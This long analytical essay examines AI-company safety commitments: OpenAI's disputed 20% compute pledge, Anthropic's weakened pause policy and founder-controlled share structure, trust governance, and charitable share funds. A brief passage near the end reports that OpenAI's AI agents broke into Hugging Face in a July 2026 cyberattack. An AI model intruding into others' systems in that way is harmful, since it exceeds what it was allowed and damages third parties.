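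According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Tech Brew mentions no reply from OpenAI about the figure. It fits what Kahn's sources said two years earlier, and all of them agreed that the team received nothing close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. These accounts make a large shortfall likely, but whether it broke the promise depends on what OpenAI promised.

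### How much compute was 20%?

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. "Secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received, and the schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years or 5% each year for a total of 20%. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

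Many outsiders overlooked what the 20% was a percentage of. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which leaves out the words "to date" and makes the promise seem to cover future purchases. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, took the promise to mean 20% of the company's compute and assumed that the new team would get all of that share.

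These differences matter because OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company told investors it had been adding capacity "rapidly and consistently". Suppose the fleet, meaning all the computing capacity OpenAI can use, triples every year. A promise of p per cent of the July 2023 fleet then amounts to p/3ᵗ per cent of the fleet t years later. If the July 2023 fleet is 100 units, the readings work out as follows.

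| | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of fleet | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% of the growing fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Assuming the fleet stays constant within each year, OpenAI has 4,000 units to use over the four years. A fifth of the growing fleet is 800 units, a steady 20% of the 2023 stock is 80, and the other two readings give 20 each. A recruit who had read that the team would get a fifth of OpenAI's compute could therefore have expected 40 times as much as the company thought it had promised.

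The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is hard to judge for the same reason. When the team closed after ten months, the fleet in this example would have been about 250 units. If the team had 2% of that, it had 5 units, exactly what the 5% reading required. At 1%, it had half that. The reading of 20% each year required 20 units, or 8% of the fleet at the time, so on that reading OpenAI fell far short. If the figure is instead a share of the 2023 stock, OpenAI fell short on both readings. If the figure is a percentage of chips, old hardware would have left the team with even less computing power than the percentage suggests, because an old chip does less work than a new one.

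The reading that leaves most of the compute until the fourth year has some support, because the research plan itself called for the most compute at the end, after the team had built its automated researcher. Under this reading, the team had little to complain about in its first ten months. But a small early budget doesn't explain why OpenAI would keep refusing requests for more compute from a team that was using so little. This reading should also have reassured recruits the least, because a company's leadership can change a lot in four years.

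The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the least demanding reading of its pledge. Even if it had provided nothing by October 2026, it would owe 20 units over the remaining nine months, and with a fleet of 2,700 it could supply them by setting aside about 1% of its machines. By then, the team for which it announced the pledge would have been gone for more than two years.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

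Two months after the team closed, five United States senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge, in a letter dated 22 July and published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). If so, they asked what steps the company was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not just for one team. Altman made the same point the next day in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

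The promise changed a little each time somebody restated it.

| | Share | Of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources it "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
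| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety across the company | Not stated |

The senators' question was easier for Kwon to answer because it asked about safety in general and didn't specify what compute the 20% was a share of. His letter kept the past tense, so it still promised only a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, though a hurried reader could miss this. Altman's post didn't specify the compute either. Read by itself, it promises at least a fifth of everything OpenAI has, but he presented it as a reminder of what the company had said "last july", so he probably meant only a share of the 2023 compute.

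OpenAI's position that the compute was not meant only for the Superalignment team has some support in the 2023 announcement. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Critics answered that the opening lines tie the compute to the new team and that everybody, including people at OpenAI, had understood the promise that way. The team member in OODA Loop's account also understood it that way. The text partly supports both readings because it does not specify who would receive the compute.

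Kwon's change to the purpose is harder to defend. In its announcement, OpenAI said the compute was for superintelligence alignment, which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models and on problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. "AI safety" covers all of that. A company has to do much of that existing work anyway to sell its products, so counting it makes the promise far easier to keep.

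Kwon's answer also doesn't contradict the earlier reports. If the commitment was never to one team, OpenAI can agree that Superalignment got 1% and still say that it is keeping its promise. When the senators asked what steps the company was taking, Kwon restated the promise without saying how much compute OpenAI had used so far.

OpenAI's leaders also defended the reorganisation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing an approach that relied more on testing the models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. The company said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Even if the reorganisation made sense, OpenAI could have given the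 researchers' new teams the 20% of compute and published the figures.

### Safety teams and staff after the closure

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a new safety committee that Altman would lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). By September he had left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). His departure made the committee more independent of management but didn't give researchers more compute.

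In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April because he had lost trust in the company's leaders, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, had gone. This is only one person's estimate, and people leave for many reasons, including better offers. It is still a large loss for a company that had been urging experts to change fields a year earlier.

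Another team closed at the end of 2024. Rosie Campbell had worked on AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of such systems and how to reduce them. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports, she testified in court that OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. It offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and left. (She also placed the end of Superalignment in late 2024, about seven months later than the press reports from the time.)

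By April 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He attached no amount, base or date to this, so nobody could show that he had broken it. OpenAI's nonprofit also holds a stake in the company, which one of its lawyers valued in court at $200 billion. The stake could fund grants, but it doesn't guarantee anyone compute.

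Campbell was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, who argued that the company had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported that several witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", disputed that it had abandoned its safety commitments. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. We can learn little about the compute pledge from this outcome, because Musk was suing over the charity's mission and not over the compute promised to a research team. The judge had also warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC News reported.

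### Which cause would have been enough?

The board crisis is part of the explanation, because the team lost Sutskever in it after about four months. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute. The team needed that influence often, because a four-year promise comes up for decision 16 times under quarterly budgets. A team with a 95% chance of winning each decision has only a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of winning them all.

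The crisis also changed the board. Natasha McCauley, who resigned from it after Altman's return, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's nonprofit structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. Campbell worried that the new members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. This turnover mattered because the board was the one body that could have ordered management to hand over the compute. Altman was in charge both when OpenAI made the pledge and when it closed the team, so a promise can evidently lose its support without a change of chief executive.

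But the crisis can't be the whole explanation if the team was already short of compute before November, as one of Kahn's sources said. The other five described a problem that got worse, which is compatible with an early shortage. Sutskever, one of the new team's two leaders, also had serious doubts about Altman before the pledge. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, which dates his doubts to November 2022 or earlier. He therefore had good reason to ask OpenAI for something firmer than an announcement.

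The vague wording let managers turn down the team's requests for compute without clearly breaking the promise. It did not itself cause the shortage, since a management that wanted to supply the compute could have chosen a generous reading and announced it. The lack of an outside verifier similarly made it easier to withhold compute. People on the team knew roughly how much they were getting, but the exit agreements made it expensive for them to say so after they left, and outsiders heard about the shortage only when the team was collapsing.

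The lack of a penalty comes closest to explaining the broken promise on its own. Once the researchers had signed, OpenAI faced the same choice as the lab in the example, and its management preferred to use the chips elsewhere. Management could have made that choice without a board crisis. The company did eventually suffer bad press, awkward questions from senators and the loss of many safety researchers, but it was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. Researchers who leave also stop asking for compute, so their departure hurts a management that values the research but may suit one that doesn't.

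Still, a penalty alone would probably not have saved the pledge. OpenAI could have claimed that most of the compute was due in the fourth year, and no penalty could have applied before July 2027. Better wording alone would have exposed the breach sooner but added no penalty for it. A verifier alone would have had to report on a promise whose meaning was in dispute. If Sutskever had stayed, the team might have received more compute, though apparently not 20%. The smallest change that looks sufficient is to state an amount for each year, have somebody outside management check it, and attach a penalty for missing it. This judgement comes from a single case and rests largely on anonymous accounts, so it can't show how often such a change would work.

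OpenAI could also have avoided most of these problems by giving the team control of a particular fifth of its machines in July 2023, since the pledge was based on compute it had already secured. Managers who later wanted those chips for a product would then have had to take them away from the researchers, which is much more conspicuous than turning down another request.

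## Anthropic's safety policy, trust and founder control

While OpenAI promised its researchers an amount of compute, Anthropic, a rival founded in 2021 that makes the Claude models, relied more on rules and voting rights. It published a policy on when it would stop developing more powerful models, and it gave an independent trust the power to elect most of its board. Like a safety budget, a pause in development costs the company money now and largely benefits other people, so the company would be similarly tempted to break its promise.

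### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could do and set precautions for each level. If the models became dangerous faster than the precautions improved, Anthropic would pause training until the precautions caught up. The October 2024 version kept a general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low.

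Anthropic could always change the policy. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the directors. The board did not need the trust's consent. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect, which gave outsiders some notice but no way to stop the change.

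Each version also contained an excuse for not pausing, and the excuse became easier to use.

| Version | Promise to stop | What would excuse Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A rival reaching a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posing a serious risk |
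| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise | Lack of a significant lead over a competitor |

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models, but it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This exception would usually apply in a close race, when a pause would set the company back most.

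A smaller revision had followed the same pattern. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it amended the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

Dario Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise, so the reversal was not a successor's decision. By the time it withdrew the promise, Anthropic had far more to lose commercially by pausing than it had in 2023. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to about $4.6 billion, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive customer usage and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

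Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if its rivals continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose both influence and the chance to study the most capable models. It had also hoped that its policy would lead governments and other companies to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly.

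This argument has some force, because the value of a pause depends on what other companies do. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it promised to pause. Competition is the most obvious reason for a company to break such a promise, so a promise that lapses under competition gives little reassurance. If Anthropic was only ever willing to pause alongside others, it could have said so from the start, and researchers who joined because of the policy would have known what they were relying on.

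Other companies retreated too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published its latest AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

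Several of the reviewers are well-known advocates of strong action on AI risk, so a different panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on their opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Changes of leadership also seem to have had little to do with the retreat, since Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were running their companies both before and after it.

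On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger than the one his company had withdrawn nine months earlier. In a message that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He made no exception for competitors. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, concludes from a close reading of the company's prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Amodei attached no test, procedure or penalty to his promise, so version 3.0 of the safety policy, which does include an exception for competitors, remains the better guide to what the company has committed to.

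### Who votes on what

A board can repeal a policy more easily than it can change who elects it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on ordinary matters, with 49.9% of the total between them |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on ordinary matters |
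| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Ordinary matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. If every other shareholder voted against the founders' candidate for one of those seats, the candidate would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't change this, because the Class F share's voting weight adjusts. The Class F share also has no claim on profits, so the founders can sell or give away nearly all their other stock and keep control.

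No founder controls the Class F share alone. Each of the seven has one vote within Founder LLC, and any four can decide how to vote the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. If Class A holders split 70 to 30, for example, so does Class F. A serious disagreement among the founders could therefore give control to public investors, which the arrangement is meant to prevent.

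In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time. Under the earlier rules, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described them in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, holders of common stock elected two of the seven directors, outside investors with preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four. Since the listing, the founders' votes decide all three seats that the trust does not fill, so outside investors no longer control a seat.

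The rest changed little between the October filing and the first day of trading on 19 November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the same five classes in the amended prospectus. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) likewise reports 50.1% for the founders and four of the seven directors for the trust.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing contained no such power, and loops inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The October filing added the Class E shares. As thezvi reads the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and employees' votes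 depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity.

OpenAI's staff overruled its board in 2023 by rebelling until Altman returned. Anthropic's employees have a formal say instead, and people who have pledged to give money away hold most of it. They may care more about the company's mission than the average shareholder does. But the value of their gifts depends on the share price, so even they have some reason to oppose trustees who want an expensive pause.

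### What happens as the founders leave

Suppose Dario Amodei resigns in 2028 and leaves Founder LLC. The board chooses the next chief executive, and the four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three if all four agree. The new chief executive doesn't automatically get a vote in Founder LLC. The six founders still in the LLC control 50.1% of ordinary votes, and four of them have to agree on how to cast those votes.

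The number of people needed to direct the Class F share falls as more founders go.

| Founders remaining | Founders who must agree | Can they split evenly? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3 to 3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |

If three more founders leave by 2030, two people can outvote every other shareholder. A recruit who trusts the seven founders as a group would then be relying on whichever two remained.

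Now suppose that one of the last three eligible founders leaves on 1 January 2032. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a translated report on the final prospectus, describes a 450-day countdown that starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it, so the founders' control would end in June 2033. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a critical column about the October filing, puts the delay at about three years, so the founders would keep control until around the end of 2034. Either Anthropic shortened the delay before the listing or one of the accounts is wrong.

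An earlier draft also left room for founders' "successors" to count towards the minimum of three, according to The Indian Express. If the final rules let the founders name replacements, control could last much longer than their careers.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders would still have some influence if they kept their stock. Each would hold about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, or roughly 22% for all seven, according to a second article in Financial Express. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with between 4% and 5% combined.

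The Class E shares expire along with Class F, so the employees' part in overruling the trust ends too. The trust's own share has no expiry date. The trust would go on electing most of the board, from a stronger position than when the founders were there. The reverse happened at OpenAI, where the safety team lost its protection when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

Anthropic has also planned for a new shareholder majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that after Class F ends, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year. With seven directors, the groups would presumably be two, two and three. As long as the trust elects four of the seven, a hostile investor cannot win a majority, even over several elections. If the trust lost the power to elect those four, the investor would need two annual elections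 to win four seats. The staggered terms would delay a takeover by about a year, which might be long enough for staff and regulators to object.

### Appointing someone who cares more

Economists considered this kind of arrangement for central banks. A central bank that shares the public's preferences is tempted to create a burst of inflation to raise employment. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises but employment does not. Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that the public does better if it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. He also showed that the appointee should not care only about inflation, because a banker who did would do nothing to protect jobs when a sudden shock hit the economy.

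The lab example is similar. The founder values the research at 12, so she will not spend 20 on it once the recruits have signed. Suppose she hands the decision to someone else, and the research costs 20 in nine years out of ten but 60 in the other, when chips are scarce. Suppose also that outsiders' trust is worth 30 times the chance that the spending will happen.

| Who decides | Value they place on the research | Spends 20? | Spends 60? | Lab's average gain |
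|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 12 | No | No | 0 |
| Moderate delegate | 25 | Yes | No | 19.8 |
| Zealous delegate | 100 | Yes | Yes | 18 |

The founder gains by giving the decision to someone who disagrees with her about the research's value. Her ideal delegate would value it at 42, the 12 it is worth to the lab plus the 30 it brings in trust, and so would spend whenever the total benefit exceeded the cost. With these numbers, a delegate who cares too much costs the lab only 1.8 a year on average, while one who cares too little loses it nearly everything. A longer or more expensive chip shortage would increase the loss from a delegate who cares too much.

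A delegate with no stake in the company's profits can do this job without valuing safety research more than the founder does, because the delegate may give less weight to the company's costs. Anthropic intends its trustees to be "financially disinterested". A trustee who values the research at 12, as the founder does, but gives the company's costs half their weight would compare 12 with 10 and approve the spending.

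It is not clear that the trustees care more. In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be unfair, since the trustees have had little chance to show how they would vote, and two of the four had joined since June. Still, Rogoff's remedy depends on the delegate's preferences, and a trustee chosen for sound general judgement might side with the chief executive about an expensive research programme.

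The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to loops. This protects them from the founders, but the trust's views can drift. If each generation of trustees picks people slightly less concerned about safety than itself, shareholders have no ordinary vote to correct the drift.

Bennett McCallum (1995) raised a more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*. A government that is tempted to break its promise will also be tempted to interfere with the delegate it appointed to keep it. Delegation therefore does not remove the problem but moves it to whoever can dismiss the delegate or rewrite the delegate's instructions. (McCallum also doubted that central banks would always give in to temptation. They might see that springing surprises gained them nothing in the long run, and simply stop.)

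In the lab example, the legal fees, delay and lost goodwill from dismissing the delegate have to serve as the penalty. Together they must exceed 8 to stop the founder and 16 to stop a successor who values the research at 4.

While the founders remain, McCallum's objection applies to Anthropic with some force. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and they are among those who would lose money if it insisted on costly safety measures. The main protection is that the two groups must agree. Once the founders leave, the trust can no longer be overruled this way. The arrangement therefore guards better against a future chief executive than against the current leaders, who were also in charge when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

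### Can the trust set a safety budget?

The trust can choose directors and give advice, but it cannot decide what Anthropic spends. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

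If a future chief executive halved the safety budget, the trustees would first have to find out. They could then ask their directors to reverse the cut and replace any who refused. The new majority could restore the money or appoint a different chief executive. The threat is real, but carrying it out would be slow and drastic. Trustees who would readily veto a cut might hesitate to remove half the board over it, and a chief executive who knew this could make the cut in small steps.

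They also need to keep their seats on the board filled, because the power to elect a majority cannot protect a safety budget if the trustees don't use it. The prospectus gives the trust's directors a majority of the authorised seats, which is not always a majority of the directors actually serving. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. According to loops, this left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive casting the deciding vote in a tie. The trust had probably lacked a majority in February too, when Anthropic adopted version 3.0, because it did not appoint Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, until April.

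The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them useful as delegates, but the directors they choose, who vote on the budget, may have one. Reed Hastings, the Netflix cofounder, has stock units worth about $780,000 at the offer price, a small sum for a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, Financial Express reports. Neither fact suggests that he would vote against safety spending.

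Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh the public good against shareholders' returns. This duty permits generous safety spending but doesn't require any particular amount, so two boards could make very different choices without breaking the law. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a researcher who lost her compute or a member of the public put at risk could not.

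The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust. The committee would be well suited to reviewing a safety budget each year. Outsiders could not easily follow the result, because Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, though the company has published safety's share of its research compute for one week in July. The draft acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

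Anthropic binds its future leaders much more tightly when it buys computing power. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. In the earlier draft, around 80% of such commitments could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, Anthropic could afford a large safety budget too. But if revenue fell, a new chief executive would still have to pay the suppliers and would look for savings in expenses that no contract protects, including most safety research.

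The trust could guard against this if Anthropic's charter set a minimum safety budget and required the trustees' consent to go below it. The trustees could then block a cut without replacing anyone, and they would have a right to see the figures. The founders and employees might still overrule them, but they would have to do it openly and over a stated amount.

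## Shares set aside for public benefit at OpenAI and Anthropic

If a company's charter set a minimum safety budget, the company would still have to find the money every year. A company can avoid this by setting aside some of its shares in advance. Once a separate fund owns 5% of the company, later boards don't have to approve the money. A new chief executive who wants the money must take the shares back, which is harder than leaving safety money out of the next budget and may be illegal if the fund belongs to somebody else.

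Nobody can say today what the shares will pay for in 2030, because their value will depend on what investors think the company is worth then. The fund also can't pay salaries with them until it sells some or the company starts paying dividends. Someone still has to decide each year how much to spend and on what. That decision has moved from the company's managers to whoever runs the fund, who may be the same people.

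### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and pledges

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, according to Observer, and its board kept control of the company. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion.

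EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, but the Foundation's percentage has probably shrunk because OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March alone.

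At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the dangers of AI. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* points out that it gave no time frame, so no delay would break the pledge. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, partly towards the $25 billion. Outsiders can check whether the Foundation meets this figure, although it is only an expectation.

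By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the Foundation's tax filing. It has kept the promise if approving a grant counts as investing, but if only payment counts, it has until March 2027 to pay out the rest. The $1 billion is far more than the $7.6 million it granted in 2024 and the $41 million in 2025, but only 0.6% of what it owned at the end of 2025. At this pace, committing $25 billion would take almost 17 years, and longer in practice because some of the grants go to causes outside the pledge.

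### How much of it pays for safety research?

The larger announcements of 2026 cover a little over half of the $1 billion.

| Announced in 2026 | Amount | AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, April | $100 million | No |
| Jobs and the economy, June | $250 million | No |
| AI resilience, June | More than $130 million | Partly |
| Community nonprofits, October | $50 million | No |

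The first two amounts come from Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026) and the last from OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The third was for grants that the Foundation was still finalising. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI cofounder who runs the resilience programme, divides it into four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. If each gets an equal share, research on making models safe receives about $33 million, or 3% of the grants approved. Counting the whole programme as safety raises this to 13%. The right figure depends on how broadly one defines safety, since biosecurity and cyber defence also reduce the harm people could do with AI. Some of the other grants may also have funded safety work.

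The share of the Foundation's grants going to AI safety has varied widely. In 2024 it gave $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research, together about a quarter of its small total. In 2025 almost all of its grant money went to community nonprofits, so a safety researcher who had expected the 2024 share to continue would have been badly wrong within a year.

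The Foundation's leaders have also changed their minds about what matters. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment, and that the Foundation now considers this only one part of the work. He may well be right, but this change required no new leader and no amendment to the Foundation's mission, so a future leader could presumably go further in the same direction. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026, and he can argue for more safety research while he is on the board.

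### What a court can enforce

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf when a charity's directors neglect its purpose. This matters because a charity has no shareholders to complain, and members of the public generally can't sue. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can investigate it and ask a court to recover misused assets. Both reviewed the 2025 restructuring and let it go ahead on terms that kept the nonprofit in control. Those terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide matters of safety and security.

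These powers protect the Foundation's ownership much better than they protect safety research. If the Foundation's directors handed its shares back to OpenAI for nothing, an attorney general would have a strong case. But the Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which covers both Alzheimer's research and helping a local newspaper use AI. So an attorney general would have great difficulty objecting if the directors moved the entire budget for model safety to health.

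Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued over its charitable mission and lost in May 2026, so the restructuring stands. The case settled only Musk's own claims. It did not establish what an attorney general could demand, since neither attorney general was a party, or how much a charity must spend on its purpose. Still, a researcher who loses a grant has little hope of holding OpenAI to its mission in court when one of its first and richest backers could not.

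California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since shown that he is willing to sue. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack in which its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. He alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He could bring the same claims against a company that has no ties to a charity. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

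Bonta also says that OpenAI's public promises about safety are deceptive. This argument could matter most for budgets, because if it succeeds, a company that advertises a safety budget and doesn't spend it might face a similar claim, even though it never signed a contract. The court has not ruled yet, and a promise as vague as the Foundation's would be hard to call deceptive.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

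On 18 October 2026, about a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that the company would commit 5% of its shares, "subject to stockholder approval". Its board could then add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic and could not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

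EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that stockholders had not approved the plan three days later, and it is unclear whether they have done so since. A vote after the listing would probably be a formality, because the founders control 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters.

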